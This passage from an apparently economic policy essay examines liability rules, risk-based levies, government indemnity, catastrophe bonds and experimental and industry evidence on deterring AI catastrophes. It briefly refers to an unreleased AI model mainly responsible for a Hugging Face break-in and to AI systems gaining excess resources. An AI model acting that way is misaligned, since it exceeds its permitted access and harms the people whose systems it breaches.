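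The safeguard pays for itself only if the levy falls by at least $200 million, so the regulator must recognize at least two thirds of the true reduction in risk. If the safeguard cuts the annual risk from 0.4% to 0.1%, the regulator's estimate must fall to 0.2% or lower.

The table assumes that developers have few assets and forfeit the bond only when a court finds them liable. It excludes the price of the safeguard.

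| Instrument | Yearly cost without safeguard | Yearly cost with safeguard | Saving | Saving if investigators trace 60% of disasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full insurance, premium based on risk | $400 million | $100 million | $300 million | $180 million |
| Full insurance, flat premium | $400 million | $400 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $67 billion bond | $3.6 billion | $3.4 billion | $200 million | $120 million |
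| Levy that credits the full improvement | $400 million | $100 million | $300 million | $300 million |
| Levy that credits half of it | $400 million | $250 million | $150 million | $150 million |

A developer that can pay damages shouldn't also pay the full levy, or it will be charged twice for traceable harm. If courts make a rich developer pay for the 60% of disasters that investigators trace, the levy need cover only the other 40%, which comes to $160 million without the safeguard and $40 million with it. Adopting the safeguard would then save the developer $120 million in levy and $180 million in expected damages, for the correct total incentive of $300 million. For a developer with only $20 billion, the safeguard would reduce expected damages by just $36 million, so the levy must fall by the other $264 million.

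The levy deters carelessness but does not guarantee that victims receive anything. Once all three developers are careful, they pay a total of $300 million a year, and at that rate it would take 333 years to cover one disaster. A government that wanted to compensate victims would have to promise to pay the shortfall.

### How far the experts disagree

A levy set at the probability of a disaster times its harm depends on the probability estimate. For a $100 billion disaster, an estimate of 0.01% a year produces a levy of $10 million, and an estimate of 1% produces a levy of $1 billion. The smaller levy gives no one a financial reason to buy a $200 million safeguard, since even perfect safety would save only $10 million. If the safeguard removes three quarters of the risk, the official estimate without it must be at least about 0.27% for the levy savings to cover its cost.

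Recent estimates fall on both sides of that line. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and revise their answers. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the average probability of a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, was 21.5% if nobody took extra precautions and about 12% if governments and companies took cost-effective ones. A probability of 21.5% over five years is equivalent to a constant risk of about 4.7% a year. For a $100 billion harm, the whole industry would therefore pay a levy of $4.7 billion a year.

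Saeri and colleagues compare this estimate with forecasting tournaments that put the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%. Most of the gap may come from the definition, because one of those tournaments defined a catastrophe as around 800 million deaths. But the levy depends on the harm as well as the probability. At $10 million a death, 800 million deaths come to $8 quadrillion, and a 0.01% chance of that is an expected loss of $800 billion. The forecast with the lower probability therefore implies the larger levy, which no developer could pay.

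Definitions matter just as much for smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. If such an event did happen, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would be by 2031. Together these imply roughly a 3% or 4% chance a year. A levy set at 3.5% of the damage would raise about $18 million a year if the typical event killed 50 people, and $3.5 billion a year if it did $100 billion of damage.

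The same survey asked how likely an AI catastrophe was to kill more than 10% of humanity by 2030. The median expert put the probability at 0.08% if AI progress was slow and 1% if it was rapid. Anyone setting a levy at the start of the period would have to guess how fast AI would progress.

When the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, its six forecasters gave figures from 1% to 40%. One said their own estimate moved between 0.2% and 20%.

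Setting a levy also requires an estimate of how much a particular model adds to the danger, and tests of what models can do are one way to get it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached a specified level on tests. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* also converts a test result into a dollar figure. If AI raised the share of science undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and did well in a further study of real operations, the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The report values this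 increase at about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion.

This calculation suits a levy because it ties the charge to something a developer can change. The result, $120 billion a year, is close to all the cash Anthropic held in 2026. If the estimate were right, the levy would rightly stop the release of any such model worth less than that each year. But all the forecasts used in the report were highly uncertain, and a regulator would be closing down companies based on them.

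### Trout's government indemnity

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes getting better estimates through a scheme in which the government charges developers to insure them against disasters too large for private insurers. The scheme would be compulsory for anyone training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, after adjusting for improvements in software.

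First, a government agency estimates how bad various disasters would be. Then, perhaps once a year, the government asks independent experts and the developers themselves how likely each disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. The answers set a scale of fees, fixed until the next survey, and developers pay a fee for each training run. Developers who skipped the last survey are barred from training a new frontier model. The fees fund safety research.

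Honest answers are hard to get when nobody can check them. Trout uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent gives an opinion and predicts how others will answer. Respondents earn money if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted.

Suppose respondents are asked whether the yearly risk of some disaster exceeds 0.5%. Thirty per cent say yes, but on average respondents had predicted that 15% would. "Yes" is surprisingly common, so it scores the logarithm of 30/15, about 0.69. "No" scores the logarithm of 70/85, about −0.19. Someone who truly thinks the risk is high treats her own opinion as a small piece of evidence about what others think, so she expects a larger share of yes answers than sceptics do. She therefore expects "yes" to be surprisingly common, and gets the best expected score by saying it.

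The survey works only if respondents believe that most others are answering honestly, and developers have a reason to lie. If one developer among 100 respondents answers zero instead of 0.4%, the average estimate drops by 0.004 percentage points. On a $100 billion disaster, this saves the developer $4 million, so the reward for honesty would have to be worth more than that. Trout suggests offering much larger rewards or ignoring a developer's answers when setting its fee. He would also fill most of the panel with people who have no stake, fine collusion, pay whistleblowers, and ban developers from surveying the same experts beforehand.

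Ignoring a developer's answers about itself stops it from lowering its own fee by understating its danger, but it can still raise its rivals' fees by exaggerating theirs. A more basic limit is that the method rewards people for saying what they believe, so it will miss any danger that every expert has overlooked. Trout says existing studies agree with the theory but the method needs more testing.

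The size of the training run is also a rough measure of danger. Trout criticises the fees for the American government's nuclear indemnity because they depended on a plant's maximum power, which gave operators no reason to take more care once they had chosen its size. A fee that depends only on computing power has the same defect. It discourages large training runs, but a developer would pay the same fee with or without the $200 million safeguard. To reward care, the survey would have to ask about each developer separately, as Trout allows when he discusses individual fees.

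Charging for training has one clear advantage over charging for sales, because it covers unreleased models like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

Trout would spend the fees through quadratic financing, which gives more public money to projects with many backers. In the standard formula, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. A project that receives $1 million from each of three developers ends up with $9 million, whereas one that receives $3 million from a single developer gets no public money. This encourages work that benefits several firms, which each firm would otherwise leave to the others. However, firms could also fund one another's projects just to collect the subsidy.

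### Catastrophe bonds for AI

Investors might price the risk better than a panel, since they lose money when they are wrong. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes copying the catastrophe bonds that insurers use for hurricanes and earthquakes. A developer sets up a separate legal entity, investors buy its bonds, and the entity keeps their money in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a yearly return, called the coupon. If a defined disaster happens, some or all of the money goes towards the developer's losses. Otherwise the investors get their money back.

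Unlike the bonds described earlier, this arrangement protects the developer, and the investors lose the money. The developer's incentive to take care comes only from the coupon, as it comes from the premium in insurance. AI Frontiers therefore proposes tying part of the coupon to a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of each developer's safety practices.

The article assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want four to six times that on top for bearing an unfamiliar risk, so the coupon would be 10% to 14%. If five leading developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support $350 million to $500 million of cover, which might grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

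The high price increases the savings from a safeguard. If investors always charge five to seven times the expected loss, a safeguard that cuts the yearly risk by 0.3 percentage points takes 1.5 to 2.1 points off the coupon. The safeguard would pay for itself with a bond of roughly $10 billion to $13 billion, far less than the $67 billion needed at an actuarially fair price. On a $500 million bond, it would save at most about $10 million.

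The trigger is the hardest part of a catastrophe bond to design. *Design and pricing of a transparent parametric-modeled loss CAT bond* (2026), a study of German windstorms, describes the options for natural disasters. A bond that pays according to the sponsor's actual losses gives the sponsor less reason to limit them. A parametric bond, which pays according to something measurable such as wind speed, avoids this problem and is easier for investors to check, but it may pay when there is little damage or fail to pay when there is a lot. A bond that pays according to a model's estimate of the loss falls between the two.

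AI Frontiers describes similar options for when a bond pays. It could pay when a court awards damages, which is accurate but slow, when an AI system does something measurable, such as gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, or when industry-wide losses attributed to AI reach a set total. A mixed version might set money aside as soon as instruments record the event and release it when a court confirms liability.

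Only the second and third choices of trigger could pay for a disaster that nobody can trace to a developer, and both still need somebody to decide that AI was responsible. That is harder than confirming a storm with a wind gauge, because an AI agent, a human hacker or a falling tree could all cause the same power cut. The industry-wide trigger also has the same problem as fixed shares, because one developer's safeguard lowers the cost of everybody's bond. Leung and colleagues write that no market in AI catastrophe bonds has formed because nobody has found a trigger that both sides accept.

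The bonds' price would not give regulators a reliable estimate of the risk either. A 12% coupon could reflect an expected loss of 2% plus an extra charge of 10%, or an expected loss of 4% plus an extra charge of 8%. Investors may also demand a higher coupon because an AI disaster would probably lower the value of their technology shares at the same time. AI Frontiers suggests that they could bet against those shares. It adds that a lack of buyers at a plausible price would itself suggest that the risk was higher than developers had assumed.

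### Gaming, politics and escape

Goodhart's law applies to these charges as it does to punitive damages, since a developer could train its model to do well on the tests behind the safety index or the levy without making it less dangerous. Auditors can change the tests without notice, but this makes the levy harder to predict and plan for. As with risk-weighted shares, it is probably best to reward a few precautions that are easy to verify, even if this gives up much of the theoretical accuracy.

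A government that sets a levy too low may not find out for decades, whereas an insurer that charges too little eventually loses money. In the meantime, the firms paying the levy will lobby to lower it. Revenue creates the opposite pressure, since AI taxes can also redistribute gains and pay for regulators, as Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*. If the levy in the example funded the agency that set it, the agency would lose three quarters of its budget once all three developers became careful.

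A uniform fee avoids both problems because it requires no judgement about individual firms, but for the same reason it gives them no incentive to take more care. Trout considers funds financed by a fixed tax, such as the American one for oil spills, the form of insurance most likely to make firms careless, and reasonable only alongside strict regulation. A uniform fee can still limit how much of an activity firms do, which would help if most of the danger came from the number of large models rather than from how carefully firms built them.

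The levy also has to cover the models that cause the harm. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, collected where customers buy the service rather than where the computers are. They are concerned with lost jobs and tax revenue, but the tax would also cover foreign developers that sell to local customers. They suggest that tax authorities first check token counts from outside the company, then apply standard rates, and inspect the company's systems only if necessary. A token tax would still not cover a criminal running a downloaded model on a private computer. It would also tax harmless text, such as a recipe, at the same rate as instructions for making a weapon.

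A regulator could instead charge for an open-weight model once, at release, for all the harm its copies are likely to do. At 0.4% a year for five years, the charge would be about $2 billion. Few firms would pay that for a model they give away, so the charge would be almost a ban unless the developer could show that its model was much safer. Developers in countries without a levy would keep releasing theirs.

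The levy's effect on safety depends on how many users switch to other models and how dangerous those models are. If all three developers buy the safeguard, expected harm falls from $1.2 billion to $300 million a year. Suppose the levy also raises prices enough to move a fifth of use to models it doesn't cover. If those are as dangerous as the original models were without the safeguard, total harm is $480 million a year, and most of the reduction remains. If they are four times as dangerous, total harm is $1.2 billion, the same as before the safeguard.

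## Experiments on shared liability

Economic models of liability usually assume that courts divide fault accurately and that people respond to their expected costs. Researchers have tested both assumptions on mock jurors and students, with only a few dollars at stake.

### Jurors who blame the AI

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) registered their hypotheses in advance, then asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in civil cases about generative AI. Each juror judged two of four accidental injuries: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan that harmed a man with kidney trouble, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

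The jurors first divided 100% of the legal fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault among the other three. Finally, the jurors learned the rules for converting fault into damages and divided the fault once more, while a calculator showed what each party might have to pay.

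Of the 190 jurors who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one of them. One juror assigned 65% of the fault to the system that had deleted the data and saw no reason to blame the company behind it separately. Most jurors gave the AI no fault, perhaps because the researchers had taught them what legal fault requires. Carro and Lagnado's participants, who judged the AI system to be a major cause of the harm, had no such training.

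How jurors redistributed the AI's share in the second phase matters more to a victim. Three jurors in the manuscript case each first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, then redistributed the AI's 15% differently. The last two columns of the table show how their answers would apply to a $100,000 loss if the user had no money.

| Juror | Victim | Deployer | User | Victim collects, several liability | Victim collects, joint and several liability |
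|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 55% | 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| Second | 12% | 47% | 41% | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 |

The first juror gave the AI's whole share to the deployer. Compared with that allocation, some of the blame moved to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI (73%). The second juror scaled up the other three shares in proportion, as American courts often do when one party cannot pay. Compared with that allocation, blame moved to the victim or the user in 26 of 95 judgments (27%). The 73% figure is right only if a company should be liable for its AI system as an employer is for an employee. The 27% figure is better evidence that jurors changed their minds about the people involved.

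A common worry about joint and several liability is that sympathetic jurors will find a rich company slightly at fault so that it has to pay for everything. Jurors made 68 judgments after learning of the rule. In 58 of these, the juror had previously assigned the deployer no fault, and jurors then assigned it some fault in only two of those 58 (10% both times). Jurors who learned of the rule were an estimated 0.6 percentage points more likely to find the deployer at fault than jurors who learned only of several liability, with a margin of error of about seven points.

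The researchers also tested three other rules under which a small change in fault has a large effect on payment, such as one that bars a victim who is half at fault from recovering anything. Across all four rules, jurors crossed the relevant threshold in 10 of 258 judgments, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. None of those who crossed it mentioned the money. One raised the deployer's share from 10% to exactly 51%, the point at which it would owe the full damages, and justified this by assuming, with no basis in the story, that the company had promised to keep the manuscript safe.

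The design may understate how much jurors respond to such rules. The researchers reminded the jurors of their earlier answers at each phase, which encourages consistency, and never said that the user was poor. Real jurors don't usually hear about a defendant's finances either, but they can guess at them, and they argue with each other before deciding. All the participants had a university degree, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey gave up.

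Nguyen and colleagues favour a narrow return to joint and several liability for accidents that two or more careless deployers or users of generative AI caused together. Under this rule, when jurors move the AI's blame to a user who cannot pay, the deployer must cover the shortfall. The experiment suggests that jurors would seldom invent fault to take advantage of the rule. Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions for hazardous substances. The rule would not help when jurors move blame to the victim. In the table, the victim still collects $15,000 less under the third juror's verdict than under the first's.

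This is reasonable evidence about cases with a known deployer. The researchers let the firms' contracts divide liability between a deployer and the developer of its model, so no juror had to choose among several developers that might have built the model. Jurors in that position might blame the most famous company, or the one that kept the worst records.

### Settling and taking care under joint liability

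Most lawsuits settle before a jury decides anything. *An experimental investigation of multi-defendant bargaining* (Dopuch, Ingberman and King, 1997) compared settlement bargaining in the laboratory under joint and several liability and under proportionate liability, another name for several liability.

In theory, joint liability can help or hinder settlement. Suppose a victim claims $100 million from two solvent defendants and has a 50% chance of winning against each. If the two results are independent, a trial is worth $75 million to her, and each defendant expects to pay $37.5 million. If she settles with one defendant and the court deducts that payment from what the other owes, she would need $50 million from the first to do as well as at trial, which is more than it would pay. But if the defendants are sure to win or lose together, a trial is worth only $50 million, and any settlement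 with one of them leaves her better off. Developers in one chain would tend to lose together if the dispute were about whether their shared model caused the harm. If it were about whether each had been careful, their results would be more independent and settlement would be harder.

Garcia, Jacob and Lambert (2021), in *Efficiency of sharing liability rules*, tested whether joint liability makes people more careful. At a laboratory in Strasbourg, 240 students played in pairs for 20 rounds. Each round, both players chose how much to spend, from 0 to 23, on reducing a harm that was certain to happen. Each player was strictly liable for half the harm, up to the limit of their assets. Under joint liability, each was also liable for whatever the other could not pay. Spending 13 each was best for society.

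| Assets of the two players | Rule | Richer player's care | Poorer player's care | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 and 20 | Joint | 15.9 (19.6) | 3.1 (0) | 162 (189) |
| 120 and 20 | Several | 15.5 (16.1) | 0.9 (0) | 171 (180) |
| 120 and 55 | Joint | 13.1 (10.7) | 9.0 (10.7) | 248 (258) |
| 120 and 55 | Several | 12.6 (10.7) | 7.8 (10.7) | 236 (258) |
| 80 and 20 | Joint | 2.1 (0) | 0.6 (0) | −149 (−220) |
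| 80 and 20 | Several | 3.4 (0) | 1.4 (0) | −123 (−220) |

The model, which builds on Kornhauser and Revesz's, correctly predicted the main effect of insolvency, which was that both players took very little care when neither could pay its half. It also predicted that joint liability would work better than several liability when only one player could pay. In the laboratory, however, the solvent player took about the same care under both rules, and several liability worked slightly better.

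Joint liability did better when both players could pay, although the model predicted no difference. The two rules would usually have led to the same payments, because average harm was 62 under one rule and 78 under the other, and half of either amount is well within the poorer player's 55. Each version of the game had only 40 students, so differences between the groups seem as likely an explanation as the liability rule. Garcia and colleagues recommend joint liability where firms must hold enough capital and several liability elsewhere, but these results only weakly support that advice.

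Much of the unexpected care also faded with practice. When neither player could pay, the richer one spent about 8 on care in the first round and almost nothing by the twentieth. No participant played the victim, so players who stopped taking care harmed no one present.

### Care without a financial reason

People were much more careful when there was a victim. Angelova, Armantier and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, ran an experiment with 192 students in Jena, Germany, who earned their starting money by doing sums. In each round, a player faced a 5% chance of an accident that would wipe out another student's money. Paying 1 unit cut the chance to 1%. The player started with 40 units. The victim had either 30, which the player could repay in full, or 50, which the player could not.

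| Rule | Share of decisions in which players paid for safety | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | 50% | 0% |
| Strict liability | 66% | 100% |
| Negligence | 70% | 100% |

Liability made players more careful, but by 16 to 20 percentage points instead of 100. The difference between strict liability and negligence was too small to distinguish from chance. The two rules differed in an earlier experiment by Kornhauser and Schotter, which Angelova and colleagues discuss. Players under strict liability took too much care at first and too little later, while those under negligence behaved steadily unless the required standard was far too high.

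The extra care under no liability came mainly from players who described themselves as helpful. Once the analysis allowed for how selfish players said they were, liability had no clear effect on the unselfish ones. Liability seems to have worked by making selfish players behave roughly as the helpful ones already did. If that carries over to AI, liability would most affect the least scrupulous developers.

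Players took as much care when they could not fully repay the victim as when they could. The model predicts less care only from players with less than 25 units to lose, and every player had at least 35, so this result does not show that insolvency is harmless. Giving some players only 10 units to lose would have tested the prediction.

The small stakes also make the shortfall under liability less surprising. A strictly liable player who bought the precaution gained between 0.2 and 0.6 units a round on average, which is at most ten euro cents, and even a player who lost everything lost less than seven euros. By contrast, the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe may be well below 1%, a level of risk that people judge badly, and the loss could destroy the company. No laboratory can offer stakes like that, so these percentages are weak evidence of how much care a developer would take.

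Liability may also change what people think they owe others. *Laws and Norms* reports an experiment in which participants could benefit themselves at a possible cost to strangers, under laws that were enforced either strongly or too weakly to deter a self-interested person. Liability rules strengthened people's concern for others, and strict liability seemed to do so more than negligence. Liability may therefore have some effect even on harms that investigators can seldom trace, where enforcement is bound to be weak.

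### Penalties for the whole group

Segerson's group charge and Holmstrom's penalty for a team that misses its target are meant for cases where nobody can see who did what. In *Exogenous Targeting Instruments as a Solution to Group Moral Hazards* (1998; journal version 2002), Spraggon tested four such schemes on groups in a laboratory. An earlier experiment by Nalbantian and Schotter had suggested that only costly monitoring or competition between teams could stop members from slacking. Spraggon found that a well-designed scheme could bring the group's total to the target, even when the outcome was partly random and when the participants had experience.

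Individual members still did not consistently choose the level that was best for the group, and some who did paid heavy fines for what others had done. A group can also reach the right total with a good deal of waste. Suppose two identical developers should each prevent $300 million of harm. If one prevents $500 million and the other $100 million, the total is right, but the first has probably spent too much on its last few precautions and the second goes unpunished for its carelessness.

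Spraggon (2002) later classified two thirds of participants as maximising their own earnings, 28% as following some other preference and 6% as choosing at random. In Spraggon (2003), *Exogenous Targeting Instruments with Heterogeneous Agents*, groups whose members differed still reached the target, but with substantial inefficiency and inequality. Spraggon's *Exogenous Targeting Instruments under Differing Information Conditions* found that giving people less information about each other's payoffs also reduced efficiency. AI developers differ widely in size and know little about each other's safety costs, so a group charge on them would probably be less efficient than one on identical, well-informed players.

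A regulator could also fine one member picked at random. *Collective versus Random Fining* (Alpízar, Requate and Schram, 2004) compared this with fining everyone, in experiments with students and managers of Costa Rican coffee mills, which pollute rivers. Each player in a pair chose to cut pollution by 0 to 3 units, and the best choice was 2 each. The pair earned a subsidy for each unit up to a total of 4. If the total was below 4, either they shared a fine of 34 points or a coin toss decided which of them paid all of it. Each player's expected fine was the same under both schemes.

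| Participants | Both players chose 2, first game | Both players chose 2, second game |
|---|---|---|
| 16 pairs of managers | 25% (shared fine) | 60% (random fine) |
| 21 pairs of students | 35% (shared fine) | 47% (random fine) |
| 16 other pairs of students | 36% (random fine) | 59% (shared fine) |

Practice mattered more than the type of fine, as students did better in whichever game they played second. The paper's test finds a perfect match between the two games when students played them first, but it seems to have used the same counts for both groups. The figures for each round still show that results in the two games were very close.

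The payoffs help explain why so many pairs missed the best outcome. With the shared fine, a player whose partner chose 2 earned 74 by also choosing 2 and 72 by choosing 1. If the partner chose 1, the player earned 32 by choosing 2 and 47 by choosing 1. Choosing 2 therefore had the higher expected payoff only for a player at least 88% sure that the partner would do the same. A larger fine would make cooperation safer, but it would also cost careful firms more when other firms are careless.

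The form of the charge may matter too. Camacho Cuena and Requate (2004), in *Collective and Random Fining versus Tax/Subsidy*, found that neither collective nor random fines led people to the efficient outcome, and that people cut pollution even less with experience. That contradicts the Costa Rican result. A tax and subsidy that varied with total pollution worked better, though people had a slight tendency to take too much care. This favours Segerson's charge per unit of harm over a fixed penalty, at least for harms frequent enough to measure.

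Students mostly cut too little, while managers were about as likely to cut too much as too little. Every manager who paid a random fine cut more in later rounds, whereas only about half of the fined students did, and often only for one round. Experiments on students may therefore underestimate how strongly experienced managers react to a penalty. But the managers decided alone, for a prize of about $6 in a good round. In a company, the person who approves a safeguard may have left that role before any penalty is imposed, and shareholders would pay it.

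Some participants privately told the researchers it was unfair for one firm to pay the whole fine when it had done its part. An AI developer charged billions for a rival's carelessness would make the same complaint to judges and legislators, who could strike down or repeal the charge.

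## Statistical studies of hazardous industries

The people in the laboratory experiments had a few dollars or euros at stake. Mistakes by chemical plants, oil drillers, petrol stations, doctors and drivers can cost millions or kill people. Governments have changed the liability and insurance rules for all of these groups, and economists have used the changes to measure whether those affected took more or less care afterwards.

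To estimate how a new rule affects harm, most researchers take the change in harm in places that got the rule and subtract the change over the same years in places that didn't. A simple before-and-after comparison would also include the effects of other things that changed at the same time. If spills fall by 30% in states with a new law and by 20% elsewhere, the law's estimated effect is a reduction of roughly ten percentage points. This method works only if spills in both groups of states would otherwise have followed the same trend, which nobody can check directly.

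### Moving the danger into small firms

A company that fears large damages can take more care or hand the dangerous work to a company with few assets. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) argued that handing it over is especially tempting when people fall ill long after exposure, because the damages are large and the company has years to arrange its affairs to avoid paying them. In a book chapter on the same work, they linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in how fast small corporations entered risky sectors.

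The cause is hard to identify because the United States also got a federal workplace safety agency in the early 1970s, and new safety rules could equally have led big companies to contract out their most dangerous jobs. Counting new firms also doesn't measure injuries, and a specialist contractor might do dangerous work more safely than a large company that did it alongside its main business.

Alberini and Austin (2002), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, compared accidental releases of toxic chemicals across American states and years. States have passed their own versions of Superfund, the federal clean-up law. Only some made polluters strictly liable, and the rules changed at different times. Alberini and Austin found that strict liability made releases rarer and less severe, but that smaller firms had more of them in strict-liability states. Small firms there may have specialised in riskier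 processes because they had less to lose. This differs from the pattern Ringleb and Wiggins described, because the number of small firms had not necessarily grown, but both are ways to avoid paying for harm.

The main doubt is about cause and effect. In an earlier version of the study, Austin and Alberini (2001) found that strict liability reduced releases only when their analysis treated the law as partly a response to releases. Allowing for this is sensible. Suppose a state with 200 spills a year adopts strict liability and gets down to 160, while a state with 100 spills never adopts it. A simple comparison would show 60% more spills under strict liability, although the law had cut spills by a fifth. But the correction requires a theory of why states pass such laws, and if the theory is wrong, the estimated benefit could be wrong too. In *On and Off the Liability Bandwagon*, Alberini and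 Austin suggest that states without strict liability may have less money for environmental problems, may not want to discourage business, or may have other programmes that do the same job.

### When parent companies gained protection

The best evidence that companies respond to a liability shield comes from a change that a court imposed on them. In United States v. Bestfoods (1998), the US Supreme Court decided when a parent company must pay to clean up a site that its insolvent subsidiary polluted. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) cites an average of $43 million per clean-up, and the one at Love Canal, a chemical dump in New York State, took 21 years and cost $400 million.

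Before 1998, a parent company's liability for its subsidiary's pollution depended on where the plant was. In seven of the eleven federal circuits (the regions covered by each appeals court), a parent could be liable because it controlled its subsidiary, or in some of them just because it had the power to. In the other four, it was liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for example through fraud. In 1998 the Supreme Court adopted a rule close to that of the four circuits, but added that a parent must also pay if it ran the polluting plant itself. The ruling therefore gave more protection to parents with plants in the seven circuits and changed little for the rest.

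Akey and Appel compared the two groups of plants from 1994 to 2003, including plants that had the same parent but were in different circuits. Toxic emissions into the ground, the kind that Superfund mainly covers, rose by 5% to 9% at the plants whose parents had gained protection. The rise was about 17% where the parent was publicly traded. Plants with no parent company showed no increase, so a local change that affected every factory is unlikely to have caused the rise.

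The plants seem to have become less careful rather than busier. They made 15% to 17% fewer of the process changes that prevent pollution, such as modifying equipment, while output and employment barely changed. The share of subsidiaries with a high-risk credit score also rose by about one percentage point, from an average of 4.3%. Investors apparently valued the liability protection, since the share prices of parents with many plants in the affected circuits rose roughly 1% around the court hearing.

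Most of the increase in pollution came from subsidiaries that were already less able to pay, as the judgment-proof model predicts. It was also concentrated among parents that were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities, and among companies whose executives earned more when the share price was volatile.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Nearly 85% of the observations record no ground emissions, and the percentages are relative to the average of a logarithm, not to the average number of pounds. The comparison between the two groups depends on only eleven courts, although the result held when Akey and Appel left out any one of them. The plants reported their own emissions, but an official audit found that most industries' figures were within 3% of the inspectors' estimates.

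A study publicised by the Strategic Management Society, an association of business scholars, found that each extra layer of corporate hierarchy in chemical companies was associated with 39% more toxic emissions. But the companies chose how many layers to have, and one that expects to pollute heavily has a good reason to add some. The Bestfoods estimates are smaller but more believable, because companies did not choose the ruling.

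### Insurance that helped and insurance that hurt

A 2001 law required oil and gas drillers in Texas to buy private insurance for damage beyond what their own assets could cover. According to the American Economic Association, insurers based each driller's premium on its safety record and its ability to pay environmental costs.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, compared how small and large firms responded. Small firms substantially improved their environmental results and produced less. Larger firms with better environmental records took over most of the production that small firms gave up. Some expensive production, which may have done more harm than it was worth, stopped altogether. Shavell's judgment-proof model predicts both the extra care and the lower output.

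It is unclear how much of the improvement came from drillers taking more care and how much from the worst drillers quitting the business. The environment benefits either way, but if most of the improvement came from drillers quitting, the law worked more like a licensing test than a deterrent.

Underground fuel tanks allow a cleaner test of whether the price of insurance matters. In the late 1980s new federal rules required petrol stations and other tank owners to show that they could pay for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana then set up state funds that subsidised the cost of complying, as the Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents?* recounts. The price owners paid for this protection had little to do with the condition of their tanks. Michigan later ended its fund, and owners there had to turn to private insurers.

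Yin, Kunreuther and White (2009), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, estimate that the switch to private insurance cut leaks by more than 20%. They estimate that this prevented over 3,000 leaks in one state in eight years and saved more than $400 million, or about $130,000 a leak. Private insurers charged more for leak-prone tanks, so owners closed or replaced them before they leaked.

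Some of this fall may be due to under-reporting. Owners covered by a generous state fund have good reason to report a leak, because the fund will pay for the clean-up, whereas owners whose premiums might rise have a reason not to report a small one. But under-reporting is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because owners did close and replace old tanks, and closed tanks cannot leak.

Insurance has the clearest advantage over penalties imposed after a leak when the firm is small. In *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) point out that a small firm can escape a fine by declaring bankruptcy, but not an insurance premium, which is due before anything leaks.

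Car insurance had the opposite effect, leading to more road deaths. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws in Traffic Fatalities*, studied all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, when many states made insurance compulsory. They used a statistical method meant to separate the effect of insurance from other differences between insured and uninsured places. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which published the paper, explains that insured drivers may go slightly faster, drive more often, or keep an old car without air bags, because an accident would cost them less.

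A later study, *On the Road Again*, looked at the minimum insurance cover that states required from 1982 to 2006 and found higher death rates where the minimum had gone up. This is weaker evidence, because a state might raise its minimum in response to worsening accidents.

| Who had to insure | Before | After | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas drillers | Bankruptcy capped what a small firm could lose | Premium based on each firm's finances and record | Small firms' environmental results improved |
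| Fuel tank owners | State fund, at a price unrelated to risk | Premium based on how likely the tank was to leak | Over 20% fewer leaks |
| Drivers | Some drove uninsured | Cover compulsory | More road deaths |

Shavell's 2005 analysis accounts for the whole table. Compulsory insurance tends to improve care only if the insurer can observe how careful the insured party is. An insurer can check the age of a fuel tank. Car insurers charge more to drivers with bad records, but they cannot see when a driver is tired or looking at a phone.

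An AI insurer could verify some precautions more easily than others. It could check whether a developer's test agents have a route to the internet, much as it would check a tank. It would have much more trouble judging how seriously on-call staff treat an alert, which was a factor in the Hugging Face break-in.

The same study of road deaths is also relevant to public compensation funds. Some states adopted no-fault laws, under which an injured person claims from her own insurer and has less right to sue the other driver. Cohen and Dehejia estimate that the reduction in liability raised traffic deaths by about 6%. The figure in the bureau's summary is about 10%, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A public fund for victims of AI harm would similarly weaken deterrence if it replaced lawsuits that victims could have won. If it paid only for untraceable harm, it would weaken deterrence little,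 because developers do not expect to pay for that harm.

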